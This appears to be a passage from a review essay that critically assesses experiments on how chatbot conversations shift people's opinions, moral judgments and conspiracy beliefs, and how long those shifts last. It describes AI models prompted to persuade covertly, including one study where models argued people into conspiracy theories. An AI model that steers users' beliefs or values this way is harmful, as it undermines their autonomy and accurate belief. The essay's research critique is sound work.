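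Apart from any demand effect, a disclosure can make people distrust good advice. Researchers could check for this by giving the same warning to people with an accurate, balanced adviser. If their shift also fell by half, the drop would reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to spot a slant. The three experiments that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive aims or tactics all used chatbots told to persuade people, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

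### Is it wrong to influence people without their noticing?

Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But people have forgotten where most of their opinions came from, and that doesn't mean they were manipulated. Ana probably can't say who taught her that traffic fumes are harmful. If an adviser gave her accurate figures about the charge and she later forgot the conversation, she might be mistaken about her old view, how far she had moved and why, even though the adviser had treated her fairly.

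So a person's failure to notice an influence is not evidence that the adviser did anything wrong. But it does remove a safeguard, because someone who knows that her view came from a campaign can discount it or look for the other side. Losing that safeguard does little harm when the adviser is accurate and balanced, and much more when it is slanted. This makes the last row of the first table more important than the other three. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the problem as a concealed purpose, which suggests asking whether Ana would keep her new view if she learned what the adviser was trying to do. If she wouldn't, that still wouldn't prove that the adviser had misled her, because people sometimes reject a sound argument because of who is making it.

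Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may also be opinionated by accident. In that case there is no hidden aim to disclose, and the developers may be as unaware of the slant as Ana is.

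## How can a change in moral values be told from a change in opinion?

Ana reads that a manager has promoted a poorly performing relative. She rates this 7 on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and after five minutes with a chatbot she rates it 5. Suppose she means both answers and would have stayed at 7 without the chatbot. Her opinion of the promotion has changed, but her values may be the same.

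Values apply across many cases, which is how Shalom Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind one of the main theories of personal values, distinguishes them from attitudes. To tell whether Ana's values or her attitude changed, a researcher needs her answers about other cases.

| What changed | What happened in the chat | How Ana judges other cases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | She learns that the relative's figures were poor because she was covering for a sick colleague | As before |
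| Her reading of the case | She had pictured a government office and now pictures a family bakery | As before |
| The balance of her values in this case | She decides that loyalty to a struggling relative outweighs fairness here | As before, except in very similar cases |
| Her use of the scale | After discussing bribery, she keeps ratings of 7 and above for acts that bad | Lower numbers for minor wrongs, though she thinks no better of them |
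| A value | She comes to think that fairness matters less than she had believed | More leniently whenever somebody plays favourites |

It is hard to tell whether someone has changed her values or only weighed them differently in one case. If Ana puts loyalty ahead of fairness only for this manager, she has formed an opinion about a hard case, but if she does so everywhere, her values have changed. This is because researchers describe a person's values largely by how the person ranks them.

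Rereading is a particular risk with AI advisers because they redescribe a case as they discuss it. Most experiments on how wording affects moral judgment gave different versions of a case to different people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people with different versions, which is closer to Ana's situation.

### What the main instruments measure

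In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of what matters to someone, such as equal treatment for everyone, and rate how much that person is like them. Their answers give scores for ten values, including benevolence, security and power, which researchers often combine into four broader ones. Researchers also tend to subtract each person's average rating across all items from their scores, because otherwise someone who rates everything highly would seem to hold every value strongly.

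These scores are fairly stable. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of .71 to .78 between two surveys of the same people. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports lower correlations from a 12-year panel, with an average of about .53 between successive surveys one to three years apart and .44 between the first and the last. If values barely change between successive surveys, the .53 is below 1 mostly because of noise in the answers. Dividing .44 by .53 then gives a rough correlation of .83 for the values themselves over 12 years. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that tried to change people's values and describes values as relatively stable but not immutable.

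The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to the five foundations of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* explains that people first rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone acted unfairly are to their judgments of right and wrong. In a second part, they rate their agreement with statements, for instance that being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* describes a survey that gave the questionnaire again in spring 2020 to people who had taken it before the pandemic. Their average support for the five foundations had not changed in response to the pandemic.

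Retest figures for individuals are less consistent. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites one study with correlations between .68 and .82 for the five moral foundations and another with correlations between .46 and .75.

Most AI experiments on morality ask people to judge vignettes, which are short descriptions of an act. To find out how stable such judgments are, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six situations. A week later the same people judged the same situations, with only the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings correlated at .66. About half of the ratings had changed, by an average of 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, and 14% had crossed the midpoint. Nobody had advised the participants in between. Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection,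 since only about 17% were from people who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the situations.

The evidence doesn't support treating stable answers as values and unstable ones as opinions. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments of sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires of general moral statements and found them about equally stable. Attitudes can be durable too. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as based on morality. If Ana opposes the death penalty on moral grounds, she may oppose it for decades, but her opposition is still an attitude toward one policy.

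### When the score changes but the value does not

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change in people's answers to a repeated question: alpha, beta and gamma.

Alpha change is real movement along a fixed scale, as when Ana comes to care less about fairness and her fairness score falls. Beta change is recalibration, as when Ana cares as much as ever but now gives a 5 to what she used to call a 7. Gamma change is redefinition. Ana once took fairness to mean the same rules for everyone and now takes it to mean giving more to people who need more. She might rate the importance of fairness at 6 both times, so comparing the two scores would miss what may be the deepest of the three changes.

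Psychologists often use a simple model for how a value produces an answer:

observed score = intercept + loading × value + error.

The value is what the researcher wants to know but can't observe. The loading is how strongly the answer to an item depends on the value, the intercept is the answer a person would give if the value were zero, and the error is chance. This invented example leaves out errors. Its three cases all depend on how much Ana cares about fairness, which starts at 4.

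| Case | Intercept | Loading | Rating at first | Rating if the value falls to 3 | Rating if only the first intercept falls by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A manager promotes his relative | 3 | 1.0 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| A player passes only to his friends | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| A judge hears a friend's case | 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |

A researcher who asked only about the manager couldn't tell whether a drop from 7 to 6 meant that Ana cared less about fairness or had just become more lenient about this manager. Asking about the other two cases as well would distinguish these explanations, because if Ana cared less about fairness, all three ratings would fall in proportion to their loadings.

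Tests of measurement invariance apply the same reasoning to a whole sample. Researchers fit the model to the answers from before and after, first requiring the same items to group together on both occasions, then adding equal loadings, and finally equal intercepts. If a requirement makes the model fit much worse, that feature has probably changed. A new grouping of items suggests that people have redefined the concept, while new intercepts suggest that they have recalibrated. If all the requirements hold, researchers can interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in the value. The psychologist Neal Schmitt applied an early version of this method to a questionnaire about human needs that people had answered before and after starting a job, and found signs of recalibration.

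An instrument can also measure moral values poorly before any adviser is involved. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports on 1,496 students who took Dutch translations of both instruments. In the short version of the questionnaire, the five foundations did not separate properly. Scores for fairness and purity were very highly correlated, and men and women may have interpreted some items differently. If an AI adviser shifted the fairness score on this version, it would be unclear whether the person's view of fairness had changed.

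Invariance tests need several items for each value and usually several hundred people. If a conversation lowered every item's intercept in proportion to its loading, the answers would look exactly like a fall in the value, and no analysis of those items, including an invariance test, could tell the two apart. A control group helps only with recalibration that happens in both groups. To identify other recalibration, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as what people do.

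### How far must one person move?

Even a good questionnaire gives somewhat different scores from one week to the next. The reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991 for judging whether a therapy patient had improved, divides a person's change by the amount that scores typically vary between two occasions:

index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r))).

Here r is the correlation between the two occasions. At r = .7, the square root is √0.6, or about 0.77. Noise alone would produce an index beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time, so a person's score has to change by 1.96 × 0.77, or about 1.5 SD, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. That is roughly the distance from the middle of the population to its top or bottom 7%.

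The .7 correlation is ambiguous. Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* points out that researchers repeat questions both to estimate measurement error and to detect true change, and a low correlation could come from either. This matters less for judging an adviser, because people who received advice are compared with people who received none, whatever caused their answers to change.

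The average change among 100 people has a margin of error of about 0.15 SD, a tenth of the margin for one person. An experiment can therefore show that a group has shifted even when it can't identify any individual member who has.

### Eight cases and a five-minute chat

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim that AI can change values directly. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight one-sentence cases from 1 to 9, including a manager who promotes his relative and a teacher who hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each case, participants spoke for five minutes to a chatbot that replied in text. For four cases, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether cats or dogs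 are better. Participants then rated the case again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter one if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the direction was random. Only 26 of the people who returned had been in a "stricter" conversation.

| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
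| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings rose by 1.25 points after the "stricter" conversations and fell by 0.50 after the "lenient" ones. In an earlier pilot survey, ratings of the manager's case had a standard deviation of 2.33. If these ratings are about as stable as ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas (r = .66), one person's rating would have to change by 3.8 points for noise to be an unlikely explanation. Ana's drop from 7 to 5 would be well within the range expected from noise.

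Teng and colleagues also report the changes as Cohen's d, a difference divided by an SD. For the stricter view, d rises from 1.58 right after the chat to 2.27 two weeks later, and for the more lenient view it rises from 0.83 to 1.05. They conclude that the effect grew stronger over time. But these figures are almost certainly mislabelled. With 26 people, a d of 2.27 would give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) far below .001, whereas the paper reports .008. The p-values make sense if the printed numbers are actually the SDs of the changes. Dividing the changes by these SDs, as should have been done, gives a d that falls from 0.79 to 0.65 for the stricter view and goes from 0.61 to 0.64 for the more lenient one. These effects are sizeable but show no clear growth, and the researchers' own tests found no significant difference between the ratings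 right after the chat and those two weeks later.

### Was it drift toward the middle?

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move them the same way. Comparing discussed with undiscussed cases, the main comparison, doesn't separate the two effects. For discussed cases, Teng and colleagues calculate an index that counts movement toward the chatbot's side as positive. For undiscussed cases, the index records only whether ratings went up or down, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the index for discussed cases and leave it near zero for undiscussed ones.

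The supplement has a better comparison, which splits the undiscussed cases by whether their first rating was above or below 5. Neither group changed significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while ratings of the discussed cases moved significantly more (p = .045 in the lenient direction and .008 in the stricter one). This is reasonable evidence that the immediate shift was more than drift, though people could probably still remember their first rating, which would have limited drift in both conditions.

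The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed cases that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed ones held steady. This narrowed the difference between them, although Teng and colleagues interpret the result as persistence. Some of the leniency that the chatbot produced in five minutes would have appeared within two weeks without it. A more useful test would compare the total change from first to last rating in the discussed cases with the total change in undiscussed cases that started on the same side of 5. The supplement doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.67-point drop was due to the chatbot.

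### Did the participants' values change?

The shift doesn't look like a change in a general value. Somebody who had come to care less about fairness would become more lenient about unfairness in general, but many participants became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others on the same afternoon, depending on their initial views. A general change could also have shown up in the four undiscussed cases, but their average stayed almost the same right after the chats. This is only weak evidence against a general change, since pushes in opposite directions might have cancelled out.

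The chatbot's instructions suggest a simpler explanation than a change in values, which is that people interpreted the case differently. To make people more lenient, the chatbot was supposed to bring up motives, pressure on the person, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. A one-sentence case leaves all of these open. If someone first imagined a cynical manager and then a desperate one, her new rating may still follow from her old values.

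Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. These ratings did not change significantly after the "lenient" conversations. They rose after the "stricter" ones, but the increase was significant only at the follow-up. Punishment is a separate judgment from wrongness, as Teng and colleagues say, so the mismatch doesn't rule out a change in values. Still, if people had come to see these acts as less serious after the "lenient" conversations, it is a little surprising that they wanted them punished about as much.

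The paper also concludes that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, because they rated the persuasive and the neutral chatbot as equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, because a person can like a salesperson and find him convincing while knowing that he is selling something. Nobody asked the participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their ratings, or in which direction. And with 53 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two chatbots seemed the same.

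### From moral principles to policy

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied something more general than single cases. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result, and another to argue from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

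The researchers scored people on both views using 20 dilemmas, each about whether a harmful act was appropriate. In ten of them the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two views conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both views reject it. The standard formulas for this method, called process dissociation, are

utilitarian score U = share of no-conflict harms rejected − share of conflict harms rejected,

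deontological score = share of conflict harms rejected / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten no-conflict harms and five of the ten conflict harms has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. The method improves on a single dilemma because it separates people who weigh outcomes from people who don't mind harm.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table gives standardized scores.

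| Chatbot and score | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological chatbot: deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot: utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle by more than 0.8. The abstract describes the later decay as slight. That is fair for the utilitarian scores, where the gap between the two groups fell from 0.94 to 0.77, but less so for the deontological scores, where it fell from 0.90 to 0.52.

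These shifts are larger and more systematic than a new rating of one case, but the scores came from the same 20 dilemmas that people had just discussed. A participant could raise her utilitarian score by accepting the chatbot's answer to each dilemma without adopting any principle, and could repeat those answers from memory two weeks later. A few new dilemmas at the end would have helped to distinguish adopting a principle from accepting individual answers.

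The scores could also change because of how people answered, without a change in their moral values. Under the formulas, a deontological score can rise while the utilitarian score stays the same only if people reject more harms of both kinds, which is roughly what happened in the first experiment. Either a stronger objection to harm or a general habit of answering "inappropriate" would produce this pattern.

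The second experiment comes closer to a test of values because it asked about matters the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas alone or with one of the two chatbots. Everyone then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. Compared with people who had judged the dilemmas alone, those with the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 SD higher on deontology, and those with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 SD higher on utilitarianism.

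The researchers used mediation analysis to connect these shifts with views on policy. They multiplied two numbers: how far the chatbot raised the deontological score, and how much lower people with higher deontological scores rate a policy. The product, the indirect effect, was negative for every policy. It was statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for voting intention on all 11. The largest was −0.52 points, for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that people who weigh outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be, while people who focus on not doing wrong prefer to leave existing policies alone.

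The weakness is in the second number, because people's deontological scores were not randomly assigned. The chatbot raised those scores by 0.63, so an indirect effect of −0.52 means that people who scored one point higher rated abortion rights about 0.83 points lower. Religious participants might well both score higher and oppose abortion, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The indirect effect would then be −0.52 even if the chatbot had changed nobody's view of abortion. Comparing the randomly assigned groups' average policy ratings would test for a change directly, but the main text reports only indirect effects.

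If the policy ratings did fall, a habit of saying no could explain that as well. All 11 proposals were for a new policy, and people who had just rejected one harmful act after another may have kept rejecting things. Wording half the proposals as a defence of the existing rules would test this. A real preference for leaving things alone would raise support for those versions, while a habit of refusing would lower it. The researchers asked the policy questions only once, straight after the dilemmas, so the two-week results can't show whether any effect on policy lasts.

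### What a convincing test would need

Suppose researchers want to know whether an adviser makes people care less about fairness. They could randomly assign people to discuss the manager's case with that adviser, to discuss the same case with an adviser that takes no side, or to chat about pets. Everyone would complete Schwartz's questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire before the conversation and again some time after it, with enough items on fairness to test for measurement invariance. The researchers would need about 800 people in each group, plus extra to allow for dropout, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, assuming a correlation of .7 between scores before and after.

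People's judgments of cases they had not discussed would be more informative than their judgment of the case they had discussed. If they had come to care less about fairness, they would also judge the biased referee and the judge who hears a friend's case more leniently, and their views should change on other kinds of issues, such as whether universities should favour the children of former students. Their judgments of cases where fairness plays no part, like a broken promise to visit a grandmother, should stay the same. If they judged those more leniently too, that would suggest they were using the scale differently or had become more lenient about everything. The researchers should write down these predictions in advance, since almost any pattern of answers can look like a new value afterwards.

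The researchers would also have to see what people do when being fair means giving something up. Participants might decide whether a cash bonus goes to the stranger who did a task best or to one from their own home town. A change in that decision would be hard to explain as a new way of using a nine-point scale. Because Torges may be right that people come to value new things slowly, the researchers would have to repeat the questions and the bonus decision after several months, preferably in what looks like an unrelated study. After only two weeks, a value could still be changing, and participants would still remember their earlier answers.

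## How long do the changes last?

Most experiments ask for the second rating within minutes of the conversation. If Ana's new view of the congestion charge is gone by the weekend, it may not matter much. Some researchers therefore contact people again weeks or months later and work out the persistence of the shift:

persistence = later effect / immediate effect.

Suppose people who discussed the charge with an AI average 60 straight afterwards, and a control group averages 50. Over the next month a newspaper runs a series on air pollution, and the averages become 58 and 54. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, so persistence is 40%. Comparing the 58 with the control group's original 50 would give 80%, because the 8-point difference includes the newspaper's influence. Researchers therefore have to measure both effects against the same control group, surveyed at the same times as the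 advised group.

### When the ratio means little

Persistence is the later effect divided by the immediate one, so its margin of error depends on the error in both. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments, Teng and colleagues scored how far people's ratings followed the chatbot. The average score was 0.107 higher for discussed cases than for the others right after the chat, and 0.128 higher two weeks later, a persistence of 120%. But the 95% interval for the later difference runs from about 0.004 to 0.25, so even if the immediate effect were exact, persistence could be anywhere from 4% to about 235%. Some of the later difference may also be due to ratings drifting toward the middle of the scale.

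*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days, the effect was 1.02 times its initial size. The interval for the change between the two measurements extends to about half the effect in each direction, so the result is compatible with no fading but also with the loss of about half the effect.

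When effects are smaller, the share that remains is hardly worth calculating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of hypothetical party preferences with more than 3,800 Americans. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI audio clips, and a negative effect can't be expressed as a remaining share of the original one.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

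The best-known evidence that an AI's influence can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. As Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) explains, each participant described a theory and the evidence that convinced them in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to three rounds of conversation in which the AI argued against the theory or to a chat about a neutral topic.

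Participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64. One participant who thought aliens had turned up at a Miami mall went from 78 to 12. Belief also fell among people whose theory was important to their identity, and belief in unrelated conspiracies declined too. The original article reported 2,190 participants and an effect that did not diminish for at least two months.

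In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for excluding participants differed between the article and the analysis, and that a coding error had put extra, spliced rows into the public data. Costello and his co-authors released corrected data in September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, the fall in belief is still about 20%, and an effect is still present at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). That makes the immediate fall hard to doubt, but it supports the two-month result only if those experiments included an equally long follow-up.

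The evidence that the changes last is also weaker than a reader might expect from the headline number. Only the first of the two experiments had follow-ups, at ten days and two months. It included 748 people after the correction, about a third of the total, and some of them may not have returned for the follow-ups.

### Eighteen weeks of kidney markets

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. In the main experiment, 632 Americans rated the idea of legally buying and selling kidneys from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). A GPT-3.5 chatbot then argued for it in one of four ways: by appealing to the overall good, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own position. Participants rated the idea again straight afterwards and after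 one, seven and 18 weeks. A second experiment added free trade as a topic but ended after a week.

Sheen concludes that only stories were still effective at seven weeks, and that the four kinds of argument taken together still had an effect at 18 weeks. Both conclusions come from comparing advised people's later ratings with their first ones. At seven weeks, the change was 0.22 SD for stories (p = .045) and 0.19 SD for appeals to the overall good (p = .08), so only stories met the usual threshold for significance. Results this close are not evidence that the effect of stories lasts longer, and a direct comparison of the groups found no significant difference in how they had changed (p = .77). By 18 weeks, appeals to the overall good showed a very slightly larger change than stories.

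Compared with the control group, the chatbot's effect was statistically significant immediately and after one week, but not after seven or 18 weeks. At 18 weeks, people advised by the chatbot were 0.32 points above their first rating and the control group was 0.04 points below, an effect of 0.36 points with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.85. That interval includes both zero and the immediate effect of roughly 0.6 points, so the effect may have lasted in full or disappeared entirely.

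Lyu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from two weeks of data on moral principles. The shift toward deontology faded significantly, but the shift toward utilitarianism did not fade significantly, so they suggest that how long a shift lasts may depend on the principle. That may be true, but a significant decline in one group and a non-significant decline in the other don't show that the declines differ.

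### What is left after a month or more

Changes in political attitudes seem to fade faster than the conspiracy result suggests. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Vargiu and Nai estimate that about a third of the effect remained in the election experiments.

| Study | What people rated | Time since the chat | Share of the effect left |
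| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teng and colleagues | Single moral cases | About 2 weeks | About 120%, very uncertain |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 58% (deontology), 82% (utilitarianism) |
| Walter | Support for Ukraine | About 29 days | Groups still differed significantly |
| Kim and colleagues | Warmth toward the parties | At least 4 weeks | Nearly all effects undetectable |
| Vargiu and Nai, on Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
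| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory | 2 months | Originally described as undiminished |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against human persuaders | Policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

Comparing follow-ups at different times requires an assumption about how effects fade. The simplest is steady decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion every month. If 40% is left after one month, then

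share left after t months = 0.4^t.

The half-life, the time for half the effect to disappear, is log(0.5) / log(0.4) ≈ 0.76 months, or about 23 days. After two months 16% of the effect is left, and after five months 1% is left.

The longest follow-up doesn't fit this curve. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a median of ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies they had discussed. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). Steady decay at the *Levers* rate would have left about a thousandth of a point by then. The two experiments used different models, which might explain some of the gap, but a more natural explanation is that part of a shift fades quickly and part of it lasts. If 14% never fades and the rest decays steadily, a persistence of 40% at one month implies 22% at two months, rather than the 16% expected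 if the whole shift decayed steadily.

The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% of its original size. The interval for the remaining effect extends up to 1.9 points, or 26% of the original, so this result doesn't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave to Save the Children.

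### Why might conspiracy beliefs be different?

On the steady curve, the 20% fall in conspiracy belief would have shrunk to about 3% after two months, or to about 4% if part of the effect never fades. The effect did not shrink, so there must be some other explanation.

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in preferences. Someone who suspected a cover-up in Miami because the police arrested nobody can learn an ordinary reason for the lack of arrests, and that reason still holds two months later. Someone rating a tax weighs many considerations, and may think of the ones the AI raised less often as time passes. The chatbot relied on facts. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, and Rand told Nieman Lab that it worked just as well when the researchers told it to skip the politeness and present the evidence. But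 the AIs in the policy experiments also worked best when they supplied facts, and most of their effect was gone within a month. If this explanation is right, how long a change lasts depends more on whether the question is factual than on whether the arguments are.

Personal relevance could matter too. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, attitude changes last longer when people have thought hard about the message, and people think harder about things that matter to them. Costello's participants chose the conspiracy theory they discussed, and the AI responded to the evidence they gave for it, whereas most policy experiments assigned people a topic. Sheen expected that conversation alone would make people think hard enough for the change to last, and the results at seven and 18 weeks neither confirm this nor rule it out.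 In the second Waterloo experiment, people who remembered the chat vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. They may have remembered the chat vividly because they had changed their minds.

Competing messages may also affect how long a change lasts. Someone who has become more favorable to a tax will soon hear its opponents on the news, but someone talked out of believing in aliens at the mall will rarely hear a broadcaster argue for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued people into conspiracy theories they had been unsure about, and later corrections reversed the effect. However, conspiracy believers have their own sources, and two months is long enough to return to them.

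These explanations are hard to separate because the conspiracy and policy experiments differ in all three respects. A researcher could have the same AI discuss the congestion charge with every participant, then ask them two months later how much a similar charge cut traffic and whether they support this one. If the belief about traffic lasted while support faded, relevance and competing messages would be less likely explanations, since both answers concern the same topic.

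### What can distort a follow-up

Sheen's sample shrank from 632 to 350 as people dropped out, a loss of 45%. Suppose 70% of a group return and show an effect of 4 points. If the missing 30% have gone back to the view they would have held anyway, the effect across everyone is only 2.8 points. Equal dropout rates in the advised and control groups don't rule out this overestimate, since different kinds of people may leave each group.

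Dropout can also distort the ratio if the immediate effect is measured in everyone and the later one only in those who returned. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the immediate effect for the conversations they followed up. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's small lead at follow-up remained after corrections for selective dropout. However, they had not registered the follow-up in advance, which left them more freedom in how to analyse it.

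Asking the same question repeatedly can make a change look lasting, because people may stick to an answer they remember. This is a bigger worry for Sheen, who asked the same single question up to five times, than for a study that asks for three ratings out of 100 and then waits ten months. Researchers could check by skipping the question straight after the chat for a random half of participants. If that half showed the same effect at the follow-up as the other half, people repeating their post-chat answers would not be the reason for it.

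AI use between the first session and the follow-up can bias the result in either direction. If control participants consult a chatbot, the effect looks smaller. Advised participants may also go back to one because the first conversation interested them. Their later rating then reflects two or more conversations, and a researcher could mistake a renewed effect for one that never faded. Researchers could at least learn how common this is by asking people at the follow-up whether they had discussed the topic with an AI since the first session.

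In ordinary life, people may usually talk to an AI repeatedly. Suppose Ana talks to the same AI every week, each conversation adds 3 points to the shift in her view, and the effect has a half-life of 23 days. About 81% of the effect survives each week, so the total shift climbs toward 3 / (1 − 0.81), or nearly 16 points. That is probably too high, because hearing the same arguments for the tenth time is unlikely to add another 3 points. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italians who each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model in four weekly sessions. The researchers assigned everyone to one of four models, so the data can show how views develop from week to week but not how they would have developed without an AI.

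### Is a lasting change a good one?

Persistence measures how well a change in belief lasts, and a false belief can last as well as a true one. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, with 3,996 Americans, AI models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Fortunately, the corrections reversed the increase in belief. It would be hard to justify leaving such beliefs uncorrected for two months to see whether they last as long as the accurate ones did.

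A shift that fades is just as ambiguous. If Ana's rating drops back from 68 to 60, she may have read the objections to the charge and decided they were stronger than the arguments for it, or she may have forgotten a sound argument she never found a reason to reject. The ratings are the same either way, so a researcher would have to ask her what she remembers of the conversation and what she has heard since.

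A temporary shift can have permanent consequences. With a half-life of 23 days, about 81% of the shift would remain after a week. If the referendum on the charge were held then, Ana could not take back her vote once the shift had faded.

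## Do shifts found in experiments also occur in ordinary use?

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI, chose the subject, and asked for their views as soon as the conversation ended, before anyone could argue the other side. In daily life, a person might never ask a chatbot about a subject such as a congestion charge. If they did, they might read only two lines of the answer and hear the opposite view from a neighbour that evening.

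A person has to receive a message before she can accept it. Chen and colleagues, who take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly studied acceptance. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

The two steps can be combined as a product:

total shift = times the subject comes up × amount said each time × effect of each thing said.

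The table applies this to eight weeks of chatbot use. The numbers are invented, the amount said is counted in claims, and nothing fades.

| Person | Times the charge comes up | Claims each time | Points per claim | Total shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant in an experiment | 1 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Average user | 0.1 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| User who asks every week | 8 | 5 | 0.3 | 12 |

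The chatbot is equally persuasive per claim in all three rows, yet the average user's views shift only a sixtieth as far as the participant's. The weekly user's views shift further than the participant's, although 12 points is probably too high because later answers would repeat earlier ones. Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result. For example, if the people who ask most often have the firmest views, the true average shift is smaller than the product.

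The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation had only about a 50% larger effect than a written message.

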